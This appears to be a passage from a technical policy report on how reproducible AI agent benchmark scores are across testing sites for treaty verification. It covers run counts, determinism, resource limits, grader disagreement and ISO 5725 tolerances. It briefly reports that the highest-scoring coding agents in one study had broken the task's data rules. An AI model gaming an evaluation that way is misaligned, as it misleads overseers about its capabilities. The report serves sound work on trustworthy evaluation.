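In the reference case, the total variance is 4.80 squared points. Repetition accounts for 1.5² = 2.25 of this, which leaves 2.55 for the choice of tasks, or a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

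This split would arise from a set with about 225 tasks that the model solves half the time, 188 that it always solves and 87 that it never solves. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, all 2.2 points would come from repetition. If the model always solved 300 tasks and never solved the other 200, every run would score exactly 60%. Real sets fall between these two extremes. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent, which passed 15 of 32 test points every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

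Parties that use the same 500 tasks share the 1.6-point standard error from the choice of tasks. If the set happens to suit the model, both scores rise together, so the choice of tasks can't explain why one site gets 57% and the other 62%. It can explain part of a change in score when a retest uses fresh tasks. It also adds uncertainty to any claim about how well the model does on hacking tasks in general. For such a claim, the standard error after nine runs is √(2.55 + 2.25/9), or about 1.7 points, and even a thousand runs would leave it at 1.6.

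A larger task set reduces both parts. With 2,000 tasks of the same kind, the total standard error of one run would fall to 1.1 points. However, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which analyses 30,859 attempts by agents, finds that adding tasks doesn't always make an evaluation more reliable. For example, extra tasks don't correct a poor scaffold.

### How many runs a site needs

For comparing two agents, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of runs each needs as

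n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)²

where σ is the run-to-run standard deviation and Δ the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. The formula assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed, and 11 of the 12 configurations passed a test for this, though ten runs are too few for the test to be demanding.

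| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 (lowest observed) | σ = 1.5 (median) | σ = 1.8 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |
| 10 points | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs a site needs. At the median spread, lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% raises that number from 9 to 14 for a two-point difference and from 36 to 53 for a one-point difference.

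A threshold has no noise, so comparing one score with it takes half as many runs. With σ at 1.5, about 18 runs would be enough to detect a one-point gap between a model and the threshold, and five would be enough for a two-point gap.

Nine runs reduce the standard error from repetition to 1.5/√9 = 0.5 points. Increasing to 36 runs would halve the error to 0.25 points but, at AISI's average of $10 per attempt, raise a site's bill from $45,000 to $180,000. This would be poor value if differences between sites are much larger than the error. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, for instance, reports a six-point gap from computing resources alone. In the reference case, run-to-run variation gives the difference between two nine-run averages a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The actual difference is five points, about seven times as much, so the parties can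 rule out unlucky runs as the main cause.

The protocol should fix the number of runs in advance and count all of them. Otherwise a site could keep adding runs until the average suited it.

### Success on average, at least once or every time

The same nine runs also yield pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts at a task, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If a model solved a task in c of m runs, the estimates for that task are

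pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose a model solves a task in three of nine runs. Its pass@1 is 33%, its pass@5 is 1 − 6/126, or 95%, and its pass^5 is zero.

In the KTH study, Devstral-2 on nano-agent scored 63.5% on pass@1, 76.2% on pass@5 and 49.1% on pass^5, so it would exceed a 60% threshold on the first two measures and miss it on the third. On R2E-Gym at temperature zero, the same model's score rose from 35.4% with one attempt to 60.3% with five.

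The relevant measure depends on the attacker. Someone who can try repeatedly and can tell when an attack has worked succeeds at a rate close to pass@k. If the first failure would raise an alarm, the relevant measure is pass@1. Pass^k is more useful for judging whether a business could rely on the model than for judging danger. A site can report all three at no extra cost, whichever one counts for the legal score.

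### Repeating the evaluating agent's preparation

The 1.5-point figure in the reference case applies when a site reruns a finished set-up. If an evaluating agent prepared that set-up, the site can also have the agent prepare it again from scratch, which may produce a somewhat different test.

No published study appears to have measured how much scores vary when an evaluating agent repeats a capability test, but measurements from 2026 exist for agents with similar jobs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each with fixed settings, and scored the resulting programs on a million flights the agents never saw. The score was the chance that a program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. Repeating an agent's whole job gave a median standard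 deviation of 0.0107, while rerunning a finished program reproduced its score to within about 0.0002.

That fiftyfold difference won't carry over to a treaty test, because the finished set-up still contains a model whose answers vary randomly. But a site could make the same mistake by rerunning one set-up, seeing little change in the score, and concluding that its whole procedure is stable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a related case in which repeat scores were close because the scoring program was stable, even though the agent had worked differently each time.

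*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) comes closer to percentage scores. It studies agents that build and improve harnesses, and estimates that detecting a 1.2-point gap between two methods takes 181 independent runs per method on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and 33 on SpreadsheetBench. Applying the KTH formula in reverse gives standard deviations of about 4.1 and 1.7 points, including the noise of the test itself. A normal distribution may describe the scores badly, because they often cluster around several values as the harnesses differ in quality.

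The choice of scaffold alone can have a large effect on a score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), switching between four ready-made scaffolds changed the number of customer-service tasks that GPT-4o solved from ten out of 15 to six. Some of this difference may be chance, because the model tried each task only once.

An evaluating agent may also build a test that doesn't work. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, had AI agents write evaluation code for 20 other agents. With specialised instructions, the code ran and gave meaningful results the first time in 65% of cases. Without them, the rate was between 17.5% and 60%, depending on the method. Some failed evaluations gave every agent a score of zero without any error message. A site should therefore try each new set-up on a model whose score it already knows.

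Graders add some noise too. When Zhou and colleagues had the same model judge pairs of evaluations three times, all three verdicts agreed in 76.3% of cases. Marking an answer right or wrong should usually be easier than choosing the better of two evaluations. Scores in *AgentLens* combine automated checks with a judge's ratings, and whether the agent passed the checks accounted for about 60% of the variance. A site can measure its grader's share of the noise by grading stored transcripts again, without rerunning the tested model.

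To see how preparation affects the number of runs, suppose that it adds a standard deviation of 3 points to the 1.5 from repetition. A site can divide nine runs in several ways:

| Design | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| One preparation, nine runs | 3.0 points |
| Three preparations, three runs each | 1.8 points |
| Nine preparations, one run each | 1.1 points |

If the site prepares only once, extra runs hardly help. If the two sites exchange configurations and use the same one, preparation no longer makes their scores differ, but both may be using a poor set-up and agree on a score that is too low.

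It would be better for the evaluating agent to prepare the test several times and choose the version that does best on practice tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that choosing the best of ten attempts instead of taking a single one raised the 5th percentile of results by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076, so the main benefit was avoiding bad results. They also found that the seven highest scores among 312 runs all came from agents that had broken the task's data rules, so a site should reject set-ups that break the rules before it picks the best one.

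### Requiring deterministic inference

A treaty could try to remove run-to-run variation by requiring deterministic inference, in which the same input always produces the same output. Thinking Machines Lab wrote calculation routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode based on this work for SGLang, which is software that runs language models.

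These routines only deal with rounding. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that making the random draws repeatable requires a fixed seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. With both measures, a site could keep the model's normal temperature and still reproduce a run token by token.

Everything else that enters the model's input must also stay the same. A tool that prints the time or a web page that changes can make an agent act differently. Even with identical inputs, different chips or software versions can give different results, so two sites would need matching hardware and software to reproduce each other's runs. The tested model, the evaluating agent and any judging model would all need these controls, and a developer that hosts the tested model would have to provide them for that model.

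Deterministic software takes moderately more computing time. In a trial with a small model, 1,000 requests took the lab 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after one improvement. If the price rose in proportion to the time, nine runs with the improved version would cost about $73,000 instead of $45,000. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues object that such routines slow down all of a provider's traffic, including requests that don't need determinism. Their alternative checks the output and redoes parts where necessary. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the overhead of this method depends mainly on how much traffic needs determinism.

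The main benefit would be in checking results. If the host party reports 57%, the inspectorate could rerun a few tasks with the same seed and equipment and expect identical text. Any difference would suggest that the model, a setting or the environment had changed.

Determinism doesn't make the score more accurate, though. All parties get the same score, but it is still one draw from the range the model could have produced. Suppose a model's long-run score is 59%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. About one seed in four would give a score of 60% or more, which would wrongly trigger the duty however often the parties repeated the test with that seed. Averaging the scores from nine seeds would reduce the chance of a wrong trigger to about 2%.

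Setting the temperature to zero can lower some models' scores. In the KTH study, DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points on nano-agent and 15 on R2E-Gym at that setting. A treaty that required temperature zero could therefore lead to recorded scores far below what an ordinary user gets.

A dishonest site could also try many seeds and report only the scores that suit it. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the lowest of 100 runs will typically be almost four points below the average. The inspectorate should therefore draw the seeds by lot after the sites have deposited their configurations. It should also give each site different seeds for most runs. If both sites used the same seeds on matching equipment, the second would only reproduce the first one's results, whereas 18 different seeds would provide twice as much evidence about the model.

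## Measuring how much scores differ between sites

Only a comparison with other sites can show whether a site's computers, software or graders push its score up or down, no matter how many times the site repeats its test. Metrologists call the total spread in results when different laboratories measure the same thing "reproducibility", which combines run-to-run variation with between-site variation. In the reference case, between-site variation makes up about 94% of the variance of a site's average after nine runs.

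### How memory limits changed a score

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, such as cracking a password-protected archive or fitting a statistical model. Each has a recommended amount of memory and processor power. When Anthropic ran the benchmark on its own cluster, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container faults, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

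Both systems used the same recommended amounts but enforced them differently. Container software has one setting for the memory it reserves and another for the memory use at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard's provider let containers temporarily exceed that amount.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. It gave figures for three of the settings:

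| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points above baseline (p < 0.01) |

Raising the memory limit to as much as three times the recommended amount prevented crashes, but most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4, so fewer crashes can explain less than half of that rise. The rest came from approaches that only work with plenty of memory. In one task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science software. With a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, while a model that writes the mathematics from scratch can still succeed.

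The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, the family of software-repair tests that includes the KTH researchers' benchmark. These tasks need less memory. When Anthropic ran 227 of the problems ten times each, five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check. The researchers, at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, ran models from several companies in their own harness and found that removing the memory and time limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised scores by roughly 5–10%. They removed both limits at once, so their result doesn't show how much removing the memory limit alone contributed.

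In the reference case, an effect of this size could produce the whole five-point gap if the host party enforced the recommended amounts strictly and the inspectorate treated them as a minimum.

### A guaranteed floor and a separate ceiling

Anthropic proposes that every task specify two amounts: a floor, which the software reserves for the container, and a higher ceiling, at which it kills the container. With a ceiling of three times the floor, a task might have 4 GB of memory reserved and survive spikes of up to 12 GB. Testers should choose the ceiling by trial, so that scores at the floor and at the ceiling differ by no more than noise. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic used a ceiling of three times the floor for Opus 4.6's Terminal-Bench score.

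This is a good starting point for a treaty, but scores that are "within noise" can still differ. Anthropic's scores varied by just under 2 points across the moderate settings, about as much as the between-site standard deviation in the reference case. Two sites with identical settings could also get different scores if one packs more containers onto each machine, because a container can use memory above its floor only when the machine has some to spare.

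The minimum resources provided for each task also have to be high enough. Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found eight tasks in which the resources or other parts of the environment could stop a correct solution from running reliably. Their rule is to provide at least 1.5 times the resources that the known solution and its checking program use, though a model's valid solution may still need more.

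Every pair of limits favours some models over others. Tight limits favour models that write lean code, and generous ones favour models that make good use of heavy tools. The parties should therefore test proposed limits on models from more than one country.

### Time, networks and the service behind the model

Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed attempts on Terminal-Bench ran out of time under the default limits. If a limit is set in clock time, a model at a site with a slower model server can do less work before time runs out.

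Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, measured how server load affects speed. On four graphics chips, a version of the Gemma 4 model produced 35.5 tokens per second when handling one long request, and 27.9 per request when handling four at once. Over eight minutes, that is about 17,000 tokens per request versus 13,400, before subtracting time spent on tools. A site that runs four attempts at once would in effect cut each attempt's token budget by about a fifth. Anthropic has also noticed, but not formally measured, that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because its model service responds more slowly when it is busy.

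A treaty could avoid much of this by limiting tokens and counting time only while the agent's own commands run, not while it waits for the model.

Scores can also differ between sites because outside providers limit how many requests a customer may send per minute. According to the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an agent that reaches such a limit and doesn't retry can fail silently, so the site sees a wrong answer instead of an error. A developer testing on its own servers would rarely have this problem.

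*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) documents that providers also serve the same open model in different forms. They may set a lower limit on input length, add safety filters or quantize the model's weights, which means storing the numbers it learned in training with fewer bits. Quantization saves memory but rounds the weights, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values while a 16-bit number can take 65,536. This rounding changes the probabilities the model assigns to the next token.

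A safety filter can have a much larger effect. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026) has agents improve the systems that train and run AI models. Anthropic's service stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on ten of the 20 tasks because the requests might violate its safety policy, and the researchers calculated Claude's averages from the other ten. A site with unfiltered access could have scored Claude on all 20 tasks.

Some differences between systems don't show up in failed runs or in scores. In Nguyen's first set-up, the agent software mislabelled tool results because of a word in the model's name. The model therefore received different tokens than it would have on the reference system, but every run finished and produced a score. In two comparisons, the local system solved 3 and 5 of 24 tasks, while the reference system solved 4 both times.

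Nguyen later tested four such differences in message format on 231 tasks. The largest estimated effect was a loss of 2.1 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4.4 to a gain of 0.4. The true effect may be zero, but it could also be large enough to matter near a threshold. Sites can look for these errors directly by comparing the tokens their systems send. In Nguyen's trials, this caught all 24 deliberate changes to the message template, while counting tokens caught 13 of 21.

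### Software that changes after the parties agree on it

Tasks often download software packages or read websites, which may change after the parties approve the test. Buchanan and colleagues found problems in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, even though its makers had reviewed it extensively. Outside changes had affected 12 of the 28. The researchers' repairs, which also corrected faulty instructions and checks, shifted individual agents' scores by up to 12 points. If one site used the original version and the other used the repaired one, their scores could easily fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

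Small repairs to the test environment can change scores a lot. Z.ai installed a package whose absence had made the agent crash, and limited the number of processor cores visible to one task. With more cores visible, that task had started so many parallel jobs that it ran out of memory. Buchanan and colleagues report that these and similar fixes raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

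Material left in a container can also affect results. The cloud service in *Scientific Agents* (2026) sometimes reused containers and cleared only the working directory, so a later attempt could have saved time by using packages that an earlier one had installed. Nobody had logged the container numbers, so the researchers couldn't tell which attempts had shared a container. Gupta and colleagues found that the public containers for SWE-Bench Pro held later versions of the code, which raised some models' scores by up to 6.9%, so a site with cleaned copies would get lower scores for those models.

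The sites must also treat crashes the same way. Gupta and colleagues count every infrastructure failure against the model. Buchanan and colleagues excluded such failures, roughly 27% of the attempts, from their analysis of why agents fail.

### Three institutes test the same models

The third joint exercise by the network now called NAAIMES is the closest thing so far to a trial of treaty testing. One strand dealt with hacking and the other with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The network published its results in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), followed in January 2026.

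AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests on two open models, which the report calls E and F. They used 40 professional-level tasks from Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode. All three first ran a common baseline with ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt and a temperature of 0.7. Each then changed different settings, including the temperature, token limit, prompts and tools. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped with the analysis.

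Because the institutes divided the settings among themselves, the exercise measured the effects of settings rather than of sites. It is still useful, since a site might choose any of these settings without thinking it important. For the prompt comparison, the average scores were:

| Model and test | Baseline prompt | Added reasoning instructions | Step-by-step prompt with an example |
|---|---|---|---|
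| Model E, Intercode | 67.5% | 62.0% | 62.8% |
| Model F, Intercode | 56.5% | 55.6% | 50.8% |
| Model E, Cybench | 10.5% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| Model F, Cybench | 8.2% | Not given | 7.7% |

The largest change was 5.7 points, or between four and five Intercode tasks. However, a statistical model combining all the results showed no significant effect of the prompt. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but the institutes tested too few prompts and models to be sure.

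Temperature had a clearer effect. Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% of its value as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. Model F was much less sensitive, probably because it also used top-p and top-k settings, which stopped it from choosing very unlikely tokens. A protocol that specifies only the temperature would not control for these settings. The report's closing findings contradict its detailed analysis by attributing the decline to Model F.

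Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes with these older models, unlike in AISI's later tests. Removing one of the tools reduced scores only slightly because the agents found ways to work without it. On Intercode, though, Model E used 13 times as many tokens without the Python tool, so it could have failed more tasks under a lower token limit.

Seah and colleagues also searched the Intercode transcripts for signs of bugs in the virtual machines, the simulated computers the agents worked on. Phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout" appeared in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one task, which both models failed all ten times, the machine couldn't find the address of a website, although the researchers could open the site's file in an ordinary browser. Another task named a file "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually called "encrypt.py",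 which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

A keyword search can't show that a bug caused a failure, since an agent's own slow program can also produce a "Timeout" message. Even the lower rate could matter. The host party in the reference case fails 215 tasks per run. If bugs affected 13% of those and half of the affected attempts would otherwise have succeeded, its score would rise by 2.8 points.

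### When graders disagree

In the other strand, Singapore ran two models as agents on tasks in nine languages. Two other models then judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and people judged the same records. Averaged across languages, one judge model disagreed with the human verdict in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Seah and colleagues report that the rate varied by language, from 15% to 36% for one judge model and from 23% to 41% for the other.

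The judges were usually more lenient than people. One judge treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In other cases, an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some judges passed it.

A disagreement rate doesn't reveal how far the final score will move, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. The Japanese institute's results for English tasks illustrate this well. Converting its percentages back into numbers of tasks gives these totals:

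| Tested model | Passed by human graders | Passed by the judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88 of 156 (56.4%) | 88 of 156 (56.4%) |
| Model B | 41 of 156 (26.3%) | 72 of 156 (46.2%) |

For Model A, the judge and the people produced identical totals but disagreed on at least 30 tasks. The judge passed 15 more of the openly malicious requests and 15 fewer of the tasks with a hidden malicious instruction. For Model B, the same judge raised the score by almost 20 points. Parties that validated the judge only on Model A's total score would have had no warning of that increase.

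People make inconsistent judgements too. Some annotators forced a verdict on unclear cases, while others marked them as impossible to assess. The strand also ran each model only once in each language, so its percentages are rough.

Checking whether an agent found a secret string is easier than judging whether it behaved safely. A treaty test of hacking could use tasks whose answers a program can check, which would remove most grader disagreement between sites. The program can still be wrong. After Buchanan and colleagues repaired the tests for one task, the success rate on that task rose from 5% to 80%. But if both sites use the same faulty program, it distorts both scores in a similar way.

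### A site specification for a treaty annex

An annex could set conditions for the site in addition to the protocol's rules for the test. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recommends several of the controls and records below. The numbers are suggestions for the parties to check in trials.

| Item | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Memory and processors | Reserve an agreed floor for each task, at least 1.5 times what the known solution uses. Kill the container only at an agreed ceiling. Show every container the same number of cores. |
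| Load | Limit how many attempts may share a machine or model server. |
| Time | Stop the clock while the agent waits for the model. Report how many attempts reach the limit. |
| Network | Block the internet and give every site the same stored copy of the packages and web pages that the tasks need. |
| Model service | Use the same weights, compression, input length, sampling settings and server software, with no extra filters. |
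| Message check | Send a set of trial requests at each site and compare the resulting tokens. |
| Containers | Build them from identical files, create a new one for each attempt and delete it afterwards. |
| Task check | Run the known solution to every task before and after the official runs. |
| Infrastructure errors | Repeat an attempt only for errors on an agreed list, at most twice, and then count it as a failure. |
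| Grader | Use the same program or judge version. Have each site grade a sample of the other's transcripts. |
| Schedule | Spread the runs over at least three days and different times of day. |
| Records | Give each attempt a unique number that links its settings, transcript, score, resource use and reason for ending. |

Most of these requirements take few resources compared with the test. The model service is the hardest to standardise. Rival governments may be unable or unwilling to use the matching chips needed for identical outputs. If the developer hosts the model, the other sites also have to trust its statements about the weights, compression and filters. Those sites may be unable to see the exact tokens that reach the model, which would make the message check incomplete.

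Even with the specification, an evaluating agent could prepare a different test each time, staff could make mistakes, and any errors by a judge that both sites share would remain.

It also can't cover a difference that nobody has thought of. Anthropic discovered its memory problem only because its scores didn't match a public leaderboard, and a treaty test with secret tasks would have no such leaderboard. The parties would need to have several sites test the same open model under the annex and compare their scores, repeating this when the software changes. Three sites would be too few to measure the remaining variation well. If their scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly lie between 1.0 and 12.6. Ten sites would narrow that range to between 1.4 and 3.7.

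## Setting the tolerance between two parties' scores

Once the parties know how much scores vary within and between sites, they can calculate how far apart two honest testers' scores are likely to be. Industrial laboratories do this with ISO 5725, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that the Bureau of Indian Standards republishes unchanged as *Accuracy (Trueness and Precision) of Measurement Methods and Results* (2003). A related ISO standard, *Petroleum and related products* (2026), uses a test's precision to set specification limits and to judge whether a product meets them when results conflict.

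ISO 5725 was written for physical measurements, but its arithmetic only requires a test that gives a single number on a continuous scale. A percentage score on 500 tasks is close enough to continuous for this purpose.

### The inter-site trial

In a trial under ISO 5725, several laboratories test the same items several times each. For a treaty, the items would be AI models. The standard treats every result y as a sum:

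y = m + B + e

Here m is the model's average score across all sites, B is how far one site's results typically lie from that average, and e is the random error of a single run. In the reference case, the standard deviations of B and e are σL = 2.0 points and σr = 1.5 points.

A statistician can separate the two in three steps:

1. Calculate the variance of the runs at each site and average these variances. This estimates σr².
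2. Calculate the variance of the sites' averages. If each site did n runs, this estimates σL² + σr²/n.
3. Subtract σr²/n to get the estimate of σL².

In the reference case, the nine-run averages have a variance of 4.25. Subtracting 2.25/9 leaves 4.00, so σL is 2.0. The reproducibility standard deviation, which describes a single run at a randomly chosen site, is σR = √(σL² + σr²) = 2.5 points.

The trial sites should resemble those that will later run official tests. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text warns against using only specialised reference laboratories, because their results would make the method look more precise than it is in ordinary laboratories. Trials commonly use 8 to 15 laboratories and about five materials. When results vary more between laboratories than within them, collecting more than two results per laboratory adds little. A trial with ten sites, five models and three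 runs of each would cost about $750,000 at AISI's average of $10 per attempt. Open models would suit such a trial best, since all sites can hold identical copies and no party's obligations depend on the results.

### From the spread to a tolerance

ISO 5725 gives three limits, each of which should cover 95% of honest differences:

| Comparison | Formula | Reference case |
|---|---|---|
| Two single runs at one site (repeatability limit) | r = 2.77σr | 4.2 points |
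| Single runs at two sites (reproducibility limit) | R = 2.77σR | 6.9 points |
| Averages of n₁ and n₂ runs at two sites (critical difference) | √(R² − r²(1 − 1/(2n₁) − 1/(2n₂))) | 5.7 points for nine runs each |

The factor 2.77 is 1.96 × √2. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, and the difference between two independent results has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single result. ISO 5725 rounds the factor to 2.8, which would give 7.0 and 5.8 points in the last two rows. A treaty should state which factor applies, because a gap of 5.75 points would pass with 2.8 but fail with 2.77.

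When both sites do n runs, the critical difference simplifies to 2.77 × √(σL² + σr²/n). More runs shrink only the second term. The tolerance is 6.0 points with three runs per site, 5.7 with nine and 5.6 with 36, and adding runs cannot bring it below 5.5. If better site specifications halved σL to 1.0, nine runs per site would give a tolerance of 3.1.

The 5.0-point gap between the host party's 57.0% and the inspectorate's 62.0% is therefore within tolerance. Two competent sites would differ by at least this much about 9% of the time.

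The verdict depends on using a 95% confidence level. At 90% the tolerance would be 4.8 points, and the gap would exceed it. At 99% the tolerance would be 7.5 points. A lower level leads to more needless investigations, while a higher one leaves more real errors undetected. The parties need to choose the level before a dispute arises, when neither knows which choice would help it.

If the gap exceeds the limit, ISO 5725 treats all the measurements that produced it as suspect, without presuming that either laboratory is wrong. If the gap is within the limit, both results are acceptable and the laboratories may use their average, here 59.5%. Whether a score that close to 60% should trigger a duty is a separate question, and guard bands (margins around the threshold) help to answer it.

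### How little a small trial reveals

These calculations assume that the parties know the true standard deviations. The between-site figure affects the tolerance much more than the run-to-run figure does. Bjarnason and colleagues found run-to-run values from 0.7 to 1.8 points, and any value in that range would put the nine-run tolerance between 5.6 and 5.8.

Suppose a trial finds exactly the spread in the reference case. The table shows how far the true values could plausibly lie from the estimates, and how often the scores of two other honest sites would differ by more than a 5.7-point tolerance.

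| Sites in the trial | 95% interval for the between-site standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Tolerance that this interval implies | Honest pairs above 5.7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 3.0 to 35.9 points | 19% |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 3.9 to 10.4 points | 8% |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 4.3 to 8.3 points | 6% |
| 30 | 0.8 to 1.3 | 4.6 to 7.7 points | 6% |

The multiples strictly apply to the spread of the sites' averages, but with nine runs those averages contain so little noise that the difference is negligible. ISO 5725 warns that the actual coverage of its limits may be far from 95% with fewer than 30 laboratories.

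The parties can correct for this by replacing 1.96 with the matching value from Student's t-distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the standard deviation. That value is 4.30 for three sites and 2.26 for ten, which would give tolerances of 12.5 and 6.6 points. Almost any disagreement would fall within 12.5 points, so if only three sites are available, the parties would do better to call the tolerance provisional and delay its legal effect until more sites have taken part.

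ISO (2023) offers trial designs that need fewer laboratories. A single site could also reproduce some of the differences between sites by testing with separate teams and different cloud providers. This only partly replaces testing by other organisations, because the teams would still share managers, habits and software. For the same reason, ten institutes that all use the same evaluation package and cloud provider would tell the parties less than ten independent ones.

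### A real gap on a small test

Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a newer and harder edition of the command-line benchmark where Anthropic found its memory problem. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, measured GPT-6 Astra at 56% using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Vellum, a software company, lists the model at 57.7% in a comparison that appears to draw on OpenAI's own tables.

The test has only 66 tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, so each is worth about 1.5 points and the two scores differ by about one task. If its tasks are about as variable as those in the reference case, a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(500/66), or 4.1 points. The 57.7% score is probably an average of several runs, because solving 38 tasks in a single run would give 57.6% and solving 39 would give 59.1%.

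If each tester did five runs, the tolerance would be 7.5 points with the reference case's between-site variation and 5.1 points with no between-site variation. A gap of 1.7 points is smaller than both, so it is not evidence of an error. Even without that variation, each tester would need about 46 runs before a gap of this size exceeded the tolerance. The two sources' scores for the older GPT-5.6 Sol are also close, at 37% and 37.3%, which is weak evidence against a large constant difference between the sources.

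Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points until testers have documented and matched their set-ups. By that standard too, the two Astra scores are indistinguishable. But under a treaty with a 60% threshold, results of 57.9% and 60% on this test could have very different consequences, although they differ by only 1.4 tasks. The parties can use a tolerance to decide that a gap needs no investigation, but a 66-task test is still too imprecise to determine whether a legal duty applies.

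### Why parties shouldn't set their own error margins

Each party could state the standard uncertainty of its own score instead of using a common trial. If these uncertainties are u₁ and u₂, the tolerance is 1.96 × √(u₁² + u₂²). With an uncertainty of 2.06 points at each site, the tolerance is 5.7 points, the same as before.

A party can, however, widen the tolerance by testing carelessly, or by claiming that it did. If the host party claimed an uncertainty of 4.0 points, the tolerance would rise to 8.8, and its score of 57.0% would count as agreeing with any score up to 65.8%.

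The treaty should therefore use the trial to set the tolerance, and cap the variation it allows. The International Atomic Energy Agency's target values for measurement error serve a similar purpose in nuclear inspections. A site whose variation exceeds the cap would have to find the cause and repeat its test, and would get no extra allowance in the meantime.

The parties can check run-to-run variation in every official test. If the true standard deviation is 1.5 points, the standard deviation measured across nine runs will exceed 2.1 points only 5% of the time, so 2.1 would be a reasonable cap. A measured value below 0.9 is just as rare. It could be due to chance, or the site may have reused random seeds or picked runs with similar scores.

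A government that wanted a wide tolerance could also try to widen it by testing badly in the trial. Suppose nine of ten sites show the usual spread and the tenth reports an average 10 points away from theirs. The calculated tolerance rises from 5.7 to 10.3 points. ISO 5725 uses Grubbs' test to look for outlying averages, but this site would fail it only at the 5% level, not at the stricter 1% level that usually leads to exclusion. Excluding a government's results would also be a diplomatic matter. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025) describes robust methods that reduce the influence of extreme results without requiring anyone to decide which are outliers. The parties to a treaty should choose such a method before the trial and still ask the tenth site to explain its scores.

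### Bias that fits inside the tolerance

Suppose the host party's scores are consistently 3 points too low, on purpose or because of an unnoticed fault. With a tolerance of 5.7 points, a comparison on one model would catch this only about 18% of the time. A party that knows the tolerance can lower its score by a few points with little risk of being caught.

The bias is much easier to see across several models because honest differences should partly cancel. If the sites' deviations vary independently from model to model, the average honest difference over ten models should be within 1.8 points of zero 95% of the time. A 3-point bias would push the average past that limit about 90% of the time. The signs of the differences also help reveal bias, since ten honest differences would all have the same sign only once in 512 cases.

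ISO 5725 recommends using a cumulative sum chart, which keeps a running total of deviations, to detect slow drift in a laboratory's results. An inspectorate could keep a chart for each host party, adding up the signed differences between its own scores and that party's. A steady climb in the total would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove cheating, because the sites may have different equipment.

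Under a treaty, the same two sites will often compare scores. Under ISO 5725, laboratories in this position should measure their relative bias directly, because the between-site variance describes two sites whose biases are unknown. If the inspectorate always scored exactly 4 points higher than the host party, the parties could correct for this, and the tolerance for nine-run averages would fall to 1.4 points. Real differences will be less constant because, for example, generous memory limits help some models much more than others. The parties should therefore correct only for the part of the difference that recurs across many models.

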